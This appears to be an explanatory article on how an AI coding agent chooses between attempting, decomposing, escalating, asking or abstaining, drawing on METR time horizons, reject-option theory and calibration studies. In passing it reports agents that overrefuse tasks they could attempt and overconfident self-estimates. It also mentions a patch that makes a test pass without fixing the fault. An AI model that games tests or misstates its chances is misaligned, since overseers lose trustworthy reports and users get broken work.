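# How an AI model should decide whether to decompose, delegate, clarify or refuse a task beyond its reliable capacity

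## Tasks beyond a model's reliable capacity and the possible responses

Language models regularly receive tasks that they get right only some of the time. A model can attempt such a task anyway, split it up, pass it to a stronger model or a person, ask the user a question, or decline. Separate bodies of research cover routing requests between models, asking clarifying questions, and training models to abstain when they are uncertain. A working system has to choose among all of these options, often without anyone having designed how it chooses. According to Sun's *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026), many current systems leave the choice implicit inside a single call to the model, which makes it hard to tell why a system acted too early.

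Suppose a user opens a coding agent (a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code) in a repository of several hundred files that the model has never seen. The user writes only, "CSV export sometimes drops the last row. Started after the March release, please fix."

The agent could attempt the task directly by reading the export code, looking for an off-by-one error, editing a line, running the tests and returning a patch. Searching the documentation along the way is still part of the attempt. The agent could instead use decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks, solving them separately and combining the results. Here, it would reproduce the fault, list what changed in March, write the fix and write a test that would have caught the fault. It could escalate by handing the problem to a more capable and usually more expensive model, or to the person who maintains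 the export code. Escalation is one form of delegation, which means handing any task or subtask to another model or person, whether or not they are more capable. The agent could also ask for clarification, with a question whose answer settles what the user wants or supplies missing information, such as which of the product's three exports drops the row. Or it could refuse, also called abstaining, by telling the user that it cannot produce a reliable fix and not offering one.

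An agent can combine these responses. For example, it might ask one question, split the remaining work and escalate only the part it can't do. The best response depends on the drawbacks of each and on how likely the agent is to succeed by attempting the task directly. There is a rough public measurement of that likelihood.

### How long a task a model can complete

A model's reliable capacity is the set of tasks it completes correctly often enough for the stakes, which is smaller than the set it can sometimes complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a similar measure called the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a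 curve for the probability of success against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both are measured in human working time, and the model itself typically takes several times less.

The humans in question have no prior context for the task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. So if the maintainer could fix the export bug in twenty minutes but a contractor new to the repository would need three hours, it counts as a three-hour task.

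Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, shows how much the choice of success rate matters. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so a user who gives it a 16-hour task should expect roughly even odds of success. Its 80% horizon is far shorter. Blockchain News gives three hours and six minutes, while Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives four hours.

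The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so two points on it fix the rest. With $t$ for the human time and $h$ for the 50% horizon,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Taking $h$ as 16 hours and the 80% horizon as somewhere between three and four hours gives a $\beta$ between about 0.85 and 1. The same curve then reaches 95% success at roughly 30 to 50 minutes, and 99% at roughly 4 to 10 minutes. These last figures are only a sketch. METR declines to report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. But the sketch does show why reliable capacity has no single value. If a good test suite will catch a bad patch, 80% may be plenty for the export bug. If the patch goes unreviewed into a system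 that bills customers, the same model on the same bug may be well outside its reliable capacity.

The 16-hour figure is itself uncertain. METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used, which had too few tasks that long. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to score in that range, for which METR gives no precise estimates. If the true 50% horizon is higher than 16 hours while the 80% figure stands, the curve is flatter than the one above and the 95% point falls at a shorter task length. Analysis choices also matter more as fewer tasks remain that are hard for models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, and the fix lowered some of them by 20%.

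In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR extended the measurement to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newer models complete longer tasks than Mythos Preview did. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a work week. The absolute numbers will soon be out of date. I expect the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons to matter for longer, because it is the part that bears on whether to trust an attempt.

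### Why an attempt is likely to fail

How an agent should respond to a low chance of success depends on the cause, and it helps to distinguish four.

The model may lack knowledge the task requires, such as the buffering rules of an obscure library that the repository might use for exports. Looking up the rules may be enough. If it isn't, the model should delegate the task to a person or another model with that knowledge. Decomposing the task helps little, because any subtask that involves the library still requires the missing rules. Asking the user is also unlikely to help, because someone who writes a two-line bug report probably does not know how the library flushes its buffer.

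A task may be beyond a model's reliable capacity because it has too many steps, even if the model can do each one. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects an error will finish a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. Real agents catch some of their errors and so do better than this, but METR found that the models of early 2025 still struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills that single steps required. The natural response is to split the task and check each part, but long tasks in METR's sense are hard to split. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each do one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

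A task is underspecified when its description leaves out information that the model needs and only the user has. The March release may have dropped trailing blank rows on purpose, in which case the "bug" is a feature that one customer dislikes, and the right patch depends on which customer the user cares about. A stronger model might guess better at what people usually want, but it still wouldn't know what this user wants, and asking would waste less effort than guessing wrong.

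The task as stated may also be impossible for anyone. The row may disappear inside another company's closed service after the file leaves the repository, so no edit to this code can restore it. The useful response is then to refuse the fix and explain where the fault lies. This is the hardest of the four cases to recognise, because a model's failure to find a solution doesn't usually prove that none exists. Escalating once may be a reasonable way to find out. Escalating repeatedly costs more each time and produces either the same failure or a patch that makes the test pass without restoring the row.

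Each response fixes only some causes of failure, so a wrong diagnosis wastes effort. Sun showed this in a small experiment where the task was to turn a request into a calendar event with a date, a start time, a duration and a list of attendees. Sun removed between zero and four of those fields or replaced them with unresolvable references, such as "Jack's usual slot". The main runs used Granite 4 Micro, a small IBM model. A system that responded to failure by trying again succeeded only when nothing was missing. With even one field missing, it used all its turns on new attempts and never asked for the information. A second system, which let the model decide within its prompt whether to ask, succeeded in 10% of runs when all four fields were missing, and often treated the unresolvable references as usable. A third system explicitly checked that every field was present before acting, and succeeded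 every time.

A system can correctly identify what is missing and still ask the wrong question. When Sun repeated the test with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, the explicit check correctly identified the duration as the only missing field and called for a question. The component that wrote the question then asked for the start time, which the user had already given. Success with one missing field was 75%, and it rose to 100% once Sun restricted the questions to the fields on the missing list. The test used two small models and ten runs per scenario, so the percentages are weak evidence about a frontier model in late 2026, which would presumably schedule meetings better. Blind retrying would still fail however skilled the model is, because further attempts can't supply a date that the user never gave.

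The division into causes also helps in interpreting the time horizon. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria a program can check, so the measurement mostly excludes missing information and impossible requests, which are common in ordinary work. Figures from inside AI companies look much worse. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. The kind of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

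Naam, who thinks the benchmark charts mislead, calculates from such data that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. The adjustment is his own estimate, but if it is roughly right, bad requests explain only a modest part of the gap between benchmarks and real tasks. Much of the rest may come from differences in how task length is measured and from the messiness of real work. A specialist inside the company does in minutes what takes METR's newcomers hours, and METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

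Some failures fit none of the four causes well. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Those models may have lacked something closer to judgment than to any particular fact or step. For now, the obvious response is to escalate such tasks to a person, provided that the system detects them.

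### Refusal for lack of ability and refusal on grounds of harm

The word "refusal" more often describes a model declining a task because success would hurt someone, such as helping to build a weapon or write malware, even though it may be able to do it. A model that abstains from working on the export bug does so because it would probably fail.

An abstention should end when a stronger model takes over or the user supplies the missing detail, but a refusal on grounds of harm should not. Passing a dangerous request to a more capable model makes matters worse. Some cases look like both, such as when a model will not calculate a drug dose because it might get the number wrong. This is a high-stakes abstention, and a pharmacist's answer would be welcome. From here on, "refusal" means abstention.

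### Calibration and discrimination

A time horizon is an average over many tasks, so it can be a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed at a particular one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. (METR usually runs each task six times, so a model could succeed every time with a true success rate of only about 90%.) A forecast of about 50% was therefore wrong for most of these tasks. An agent that could tell in advance which tasks it would reliably complete or fail would know when to attempt a task and when to do something else.

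The model needs in-advance confidence, an estimate of its probability of success made before the attempt. Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good these estimates are. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed success rates. For example, a calibrated model completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Discrimination is how well the estimates rank successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

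Suppose a model reads ten bug reports and estimates its chance of fixing each bug at 98%, 96%, 94%, 92%, 90%, 88%, 86%, 84%, 82% and 80%. It then attempts all ten, fixes the first four and fails on the other six. The success had the higher estimate in all 24 possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 1. But the estimates averaged 89% and the success rate was 40%, so the model was overconfident by 49 percentage points. An agent that attempted any task with an estimate above 50% would attempt all ten and return six bad patches.

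This fault is easy to correct. Anyone with a record of the outcomes can move the threshold to 91%, and the agent will then attempt exactly the four bugs it can fix, at least as long as new bugs resemble the old ones. A model with the reverse fault might give 40% to all ten reports. It would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and no threshold would separate the bugs it can fix from those it cannot.

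*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model it tested, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, was overconfident about coding tasks, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete.

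## Comparing the expected cost of each response

To choose a response, an agent needs to know more than its chance of success, even if it can estimate that chance perfectly. It also needs to know how bad a wrong answer or a refusal would be and what resources each alternative would use. It can then calculate the expected cost of every response and choose the response with the lowest.

### Chow's rule for refusing

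The simplest case has only two responses, answering and refusing. Chow (1957) studied it for machines that read characters. The study assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the design with the lowest average cost. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the general cost-based model to a paper Chow published in 1970. The model's solution is now known as Chow's rule.

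Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs $C_e$ and a refusal costs $C_r$. If the best available answer is correct with probability $p$, giving it costs $(1-p)C_e$ on average. Refusing is at least as cheap whenever

$$p \le 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If a wrong answer costs 100 and a refusal costs 25, the agent should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The cost of refusing can vary from one input to the next, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Refusing to fix the export bug does little harm when the maintainer is at the next desk, but much more the night before a release.

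The agent only needs to know whether its probability of being correct is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the case where the cost of a refusal is one fifth the cost of an error. The threshold is then 80%, so the agent makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%, and it needs a precise estimate only for tasks where the probability is close to 80%.

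Each further reduction in errors also requires more refusals than the one before. Chow showed in 1970 that the slope of the curve relating errors to refusals equals the rejection threshold, a result that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. Suppose an agent refuses any task with more than a 25% chance of error. It gets about a quarter of the tasks just under that threshold wrong, so refusing another 100 of them prevents about 25 errors and loses about 75 correct answers. At a 5% threshold, refusing another 100 prevents about 5 errors and loses about 95 correct answers.

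### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a cost to refusal regardless of what happens afterwards. Often somebody else takes over the task, and the real cost then depends on how well they do it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named this problem learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. They describe a model that screens for melanoma and passes difficult cases to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass them on. But if the doctor is even worse, the model should diagnose these cases itself, despite its uncertainty. The model should also defer on illnesses the doctor knows well, even when it is fairly confident.

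Madras and colleagues proved that refusal with a fixed penalty is the special case of deferral in which the other decision-maker has the same loss on every input, for instance because they are always right. Real records of human decisions were hard to get, so the researchers tested the idea with small neural networks on partly synthetic data, simulating decision-makers who had extra information, were biased against one group, or were unreliable on some subgroups. Models trained to account for the decision-maker made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both.

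Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule. Let $p(x)$ be the model's chance of being right on input $x$ and $q(x)$ the expert's chance on the same input. If consulting the expert costs $c(x)$, measured in units of one error, the model should defer when

$$p(x) \le q(x) - c(x)$$

$q(x)$ is hard to estimate because the expert may know things that the model has no access to, such as why the March release changed the export code, and the model has to estimate from the bug report alone how much that knowledge will help. Mozannar and Sontag assume access to a sample of the expert's past decisions, but few software teams record which kinds of bug their maintainer fixes correctly.

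If the model is still being trained, the expert's strengths should also affect what the model learns. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the model can only learn a straight-line boundary. The model fits neither group well if it is trained on all the cases. If it is trained to leave the larger group to the expert, it can fit the smaller one, and the two together make fewer errors. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews later work that extends the method to several experts.

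### The value of a question

Asking the user differs from deferring because the agent keeps the task and gets information. Value-of-information methods put a price on that information. Sun, who cites work from the 1960s for the idea, describes them as weighing the expected gain from the information against its cost. Writing $a$ for a response, $s$ for the user's answer and $C(a)$ for the cost that results, the value of the question is

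$$V = \min_a \mathbb{E}[C(a)] - \mathbb{E}_s\left[\min_a \mathbb{E}[C(a) \mid s]\right]$$

The first term is the expected cost of the best response without asking. The second is the average cost when the agent hears the answer and then picks the best response given that answer. If $V$ is larger than the cost of the question, the agent should ask.

A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. The user who reported the export bug could say which of the product's three exports drops the row. If all three share one function that writes the file, the agent will edit that function regardless, so it should not ask. If the exports use separate code, the answer may keep the agent from repairing the wrong one.

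### A worked example

This example returns to the export bug, with invented numbers. A wrong patch costs 100 and a refusal costs 25. The table gives the cost and chance of success of the other four responses. The last column includes the effect of a check, such as a test suite, that costs 3, catches 90% of wrong patches and never rejects a correct one. If a patch fails the check, the agent refuses.

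| Response | Cost of the work | Chance of success | Expected cost | Expected cost with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1 | 0.70 | 31 | 13.8 |
| Decompose | 5 | 0.85 | 20 | 12.9 |
| Escalate | 10 | 0.92 | 18 | 15.6 |
| Ask, then attempt | 7 | 0.90 | 17 | 13.3 |
| Refuse | – | – | 25 | 25 |

Without the check, asking has the lowest expected cost, at 7 + 0.10 × 100 = 17. A bare attempt has a higher expected cost than refusing, as it would whenever the chance of success was below 76%. That threshold is Chow's 75% plus one percentage point for the work of the attempt.

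Escalation sets a higher bar. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the threshold for a language model that can pass its task to a stronger one. With $q$ for the stronger model's chance of success, $\gamma$ for the cost of escalating, $L$ for the cost of a wrong answer and $k$ for the cost of the work the weaker model still has to do, it should escalate when its own chance is below

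$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{k}{L}$$

Here that is 0.92 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.83. An agent with an 80% chance of fixing the bug would pass Chow's test and attempt the fix at an expected cost of 21, although escalating has an expected cost of only 18.

Asking the user accounts for 6 of the 7 units in its row. It cuts the expected cost of an attempt from 31 to 11. An agent that couldn't ask would escalate, at an expected cost of 18, so the question is worth 18 − 11 = 7 rather than 31 − 11 = 20. That is only one unit more than the cost of asking, so if the user were slightly busier, escalating would be the better choice.

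With the check, decomposition becomes the response with the lowest expected cost. A wrong patch now costs 25 if the check catches it and 100 if it doesn't, which averages 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 100 = 32.5. This is about a third of the previous cost, so a higher chance of success saves less, and responses that cost less to carry out compare better with those that cost more. The cost of running the check is the same for all four responses, so it doesn't affect their order.

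The average cost of a failure determines the whole ranking. Below about 27, a bare attempt has the lowest expected cost of the four procedures. Decomposing has the lowest from there to 40, and asking from 40 to 150. If a wrong, unchecked patch cost 160, the agent should escalate, and above about 188 it should refuse. Decomposing has the lowest expected cost when the check catches between 80% and about 98% of errors. Above that, the agent should attempt the fix, even though an attempt is the procedure most likely to fail.

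Verifiability also affects when an agent should refuse. With the 90% check in place, an attempt has a lower expected cost than a refusal at any chance of success above about 35%, down from 76%. So an agent that estimates its chance of success but ignores whether anyone can check the result will refuse many tasks it should try. An agent could do better still by escalating after a failed check instead of refusing, as a cascade does. These gains depend on the check running before the patch takes effect, because a test suite that runs after the patch has sent out wrong bills reduces that cost much less.

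### Unknown probabilities, repeated choices and mixed costs

The example assumes that every probability is known. Chow (1957) similarly assumed that the shapes of the characters and the statistics of the noise were known. An agent has only estimates, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A coding agent could similarly have one threshold for interface changes and another for database work, each set from a record of past outcomes.

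Small errors in the estimates add little to the expected cost. If asking succeeds 88% of the time rather than 90%, escalation becomes the better choice, but asking anyway costs only one unit more. Large errors can add much more. Suppose the agent is overconfident, as Barkan and colleagues found models to be in 2025, and puts its chance of success in a bare attempt at 90%. It expects the attempt to cost 11, but the average cost is 31, which is 14 more than asking. With the check in place, the same mistake adds less than one unit, because a bare attempt is then nearly as good as decomposition. A good check therefore partly makes up for poor calibration, which is useful if checks are easier to improve than calibration.

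Where no such check exists, calibration matters more. Shaikh proves a bound on the extra loss that results when an agent misestimates its own chance of success, and concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer decision rule. The proof assumes that the signals a model produces as it works are independent of one another, given whether its answer will be right. Shaikh acknowledges that this simplification is unrealistic.

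The table also undervalues responses that leave later choices open, because it assumes the agent chooses only once. An agent that asks a question can choose again after hearing the answer. Suppose the answer reveals an easy bug 75% of the time and a hard one 25% of the time, and the agent fixes 98% of the easy bugs and 66% of the hard ones. Its average success rate is still 90%. But if it attempts the easy bugs and escalates the hard ones, its expected cost without the check falls from 17 to 12.75, provided that the stronger model still fixes 92% of the hard ones.

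Shaikh points out that an agent unsure whether to escalate partway through an attempt may do better to continue for a few steps, because what happens next may show whether it is on track. In August 2026, Shaikh tested mid-answer escalation on coding tasks, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model to the 7-billion-parameter version. Escalating mid-answer gave better results for the same cost than waiting for a complete answer before deciding. The test used one fixed threshold, so it supports early escalation but doesn't measure the value of continuing for a few steps before deciding. Both models are also very small by the standards of late 2026.

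The cost figures are harder to justify than the arithmetic. The operator pays for computation, the user spends time answering questions, and the customers suffer from a bad patch. Sun defines the value of an action as its reward minus a weighted sum of its costs, so someone has to choose weights that convert the user's minutes into the operator's dollars. Those weights can change the decision. If the question to the user counted as 8 rather than 6, the agent without a check would escalate. Before comparing actions, Sun excludes any that would break a budget, a deadline or a cap on the number of turns.

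A model can also have a low expected cost overall while making most of its mistakes on one group of patients. Madras and colleagues addressed this by adding a penalty for unequal error rates between groups to the quantity their model minimises.

### Errors that cannot be undone

An expected-cost calculation can account for a very large loss if its size and probability are known. But an agent usually learns such probabilities from experience, and it can't safely run a command repeatedly to learn how often the command destroys the production database. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether an agent can avoid such irreparable mistakes if it can ask a mentor for help.

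In this model, the agent faces a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. Its overall chance is the product of these probabilities, so small risks compound as small errors do in a long task. The aim is for the agent, over a long enough series, to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking in a shrinking share of situations.

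Plaut and colleagues first proved that for any agent that asks a mentor for help in a vanishing share of situations, there is an environment in which the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and makes the safe action in each region unrelated to that in the next. The agent can't ask about most of the regions, so it has to guess, and it is wrong often enough for the risks to accumulate.

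The aim becomes achievable under two conditions. First, advice must carry over between similar situations, so that using the mentor's action from one situation in another adds risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. Second, the agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from examples. Formally, the set must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are spread out rather than concentrated on points that an adversary picks. Both dimensions measure how freely the policies in the set can match arbitrary patterns of actions.

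To achieve this aim, the agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. In familiar situations, it follows a policy drawn according to the weights, but occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep learning. Before taking an action, it always asks if the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action. The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how much harm a wrong action can do.

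Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* to environments where actions affect later situations, so one mistake can ruin everything after it. Their agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, on average, over a long enough series of situations. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. When each situation has many relevant features, the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of situations. With ten features and a million situations, their bound is roughly half a million questions, before constant factors.

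The agent must also measure unfamiliarity perfectly, which no current method does. For a coding agent, a delete command with a dry-run flag looks almost identical to one without it, but the guarantee holds only if the agent's distance measure puts the two far apart. Both papers compare the agent with its mentor, so the guarantee is nearly worthless if the mentor is careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

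In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has nobody to ask and can only act or refuse. Refusing earns nothing, while acting earns at most 1 and has no limit on its possible loss. An agent that always refuses never improves, because refusing doesn't reveal what acting would have done. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar it is, can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that if every input is far from anything familiar, no agent can learn safely and the best strategy is to refuse every time.

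Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm. The result is a theorem about a simple mathematical agent, and applying it to a language model takes some judgment. But it gives a reason to distrust a favourable expected cost when an action is both irreversible and unfamiliar, because the agent has no relevant record for estimating its chance of success. If fixing the export bug means rewriting live customer records in a way the agent has never tried, and the maintainer is asleep, the agent should leave the records alone until morning.

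## Predicting success before the attempt

The expected-cost comparison for the export bug used an invented 70% chance that a bare attempt would succeed. A real agent has to estimate this chance from the bug report and perhaps a look at the repository. It can do so in four main ways.

| Source of the forecast | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | The task description | A stated percentage | The percentage is too high |
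| Linear probe | The model's internal activations, plus a record of questions it got right and wrong | A probability | Accuracy drops on kinds of task that the record lacks |
| Several short attempts | The task, run several times | How often the attempts agree or pass a check | The attempts share a mistake or stop before the hard part |
| Task features and past record | The task's text and graded results on earlier tasks | The success rate on similar tasks | Tasks that look alike differ in difficulty |

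Even a good forecast of success doesn't determine how an agent should respond, because an agent that will probably fail may need a fact, a clearer request or a stronger model.

### Asking the model for a probability

This research started with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", to measure whether a language model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) adapted the idea to agents, whose success depends on a long series of edits, commands and test runs rather than on remembering a fact.

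In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues published three experiments on models' predictions of their own success, covering the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In the first, a model read each of the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark and gave its percentage chance of solving it in one try. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The model attempted the tasks separately from making the predictions.

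All the models were overconfident, and the newer and larger ones generally ranked the tasks no better than the older ones. Claude models were a partial exception. Their overconfidence fell steadily as they became more capable, and their AUROC seemed to improve, although most still scored below several Llama and GPT models.

Overconfidence can fall partly because a model solves more tasks. No estimate can exceed 100%, so a model that solves 90% of a benchmark can be overconfident by at most 10 points on average, even if it gives every task a 100% chance. In that case its AUROC would be 0.5, meaning its estimates don't distinguish the tasks it solves from those it fails. For strong models, discrimination is therefore more informative than average overconfidence.

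Three frontier models were poor at predicting which tasks they would solve when Kaddour and colleagues tested them on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes about four files on average. For each model, a separate agent running on the same model read the task and the repository, without editing or running anything, and estimated the chance of success. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of the tasks. The AUROCs are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

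A perfect forecaster would still score below 1, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. METR's results for GPT-5 give a rough idea of the ceiling. If a model always solves a third of its tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, a forecaster that predicted exactly those probabilities would score 0.94. The mix on SWE-bench Pro may differ, but random variation between attempts probably doesn't fully explain scores near 0.6.

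*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared models' estimates of their own success rates with the results of 32 attempts at each task. The tasks involved command-line work, such as configuring a system or repairing a repository. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models for this work, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and by 15 on a harder one. Two models with 9 billion parameters, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

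Used directly as probabilities, these estimates were less accurate than each model's average success rate applied to every task. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier benchmark, where it succeeded 73% of the time. An estimate of 73% for every task would have scored about 0.20. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, while a constant estimate would have given each of them just under 0.25. The models' estimates may still help to rank tasks, which a constant cannot do, but an operator who needs a probability for a cost calculation would do better to use the model's average success rate.

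GLM-5.2 solves 62% of the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the best systems on the leaderboard solve 87%. Even if those systems predicted success on every task, they would be overconfident by only 13 points on average. GLM-5.2's results don't show how well the best systems would predict which tasks they will fail.

A team might want a broader forecast, such as whether a model is good at database work in general. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and three smaller models could make such forecasts about themselves. Each model read a description of a dataset and rated how well it would predict one column from the others, such as whether a flight was late. It gave its rating as a predicted accuracy score, on a scale from 1 to 5 and on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 31 datasets, GPT-4o's ratings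 had some correlation with its performance, while the smaller models' ratings had almost none. All four models are now old, and the stronger one did better, so current models may rate themselves more accurately.

### Whether models act on their estimates

An overconfident agent could still decide well if it demanded a wide margin of safety. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, which offered a model nine work contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned one dollar and a wrong one cost one dollar. With a chance of success $p$, accepting earns $2p - 1$ dollars on average, so a model that cares only about average profit should accept whenever $p$ is above 50%.

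The researchers took the feasible contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved, and the infeasible ones from 193 tasks that all of them had failed. They ran every possible order of feasible and infeasible tasks, for a total of 512 games. Accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average, and perfect foresight would have earned 50 cents per contract. The model could see its earlier contracts and results, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

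Every model remained overconfident after repeated failures, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more as the game went on. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, the same share a perfect forecaster would accept. Its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at distinguishing tasks it could do from tasks it couldn't. Being more selective still raised its profit, because the tasks it rated highest were more often feasible. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved greatly, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing.

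To find out whether the decisions followed from the estimates, the researchers grouped them by the model's winnings so far, $w$. Within each group, they looked for a threshold $p_T(w)$ above which the model accepted. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. A rational agent at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility for money, $u$, must satisfy

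$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \bigl(1 - p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Fixing $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$ and solving the equation one dollar at a time gives the model's whole utility function. For every model, utility rose with money, as it should for a rational agent. All the models were also risk-averse, accepting only when the odds were better than even.

The decisions were therefore roughly rational given the estimates, and the bad estimates caused most of the losses. This suggests that correcting a model's probability estimates would improve its choices without a new decision rule. But the game stated the penalty in dollars and reminded the model to decline when unsure, and few bug reports include either.

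### Revising the estimate during the work

An agent with a poor first estimate might correct it after seeing more of the task. In the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues in code repositories. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls and estimated its chance of success after each call.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Their AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models improved modestly, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

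Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved the other way when a separate agent read the transcript at three points in an attempt. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, while the true success rate was 27%. It fell by a similar amount whether the attempt later succeeded or failed, so the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. An agent may rate its own unfinished work higher than an observer does, or the difference may come from the models and tasks. The extra information did not help the Claude models predict the result partway through.

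### Reading the model's activations

A probe does not rely on what a model says about itself. While a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe takes the list $h$ from one layer at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}}$$

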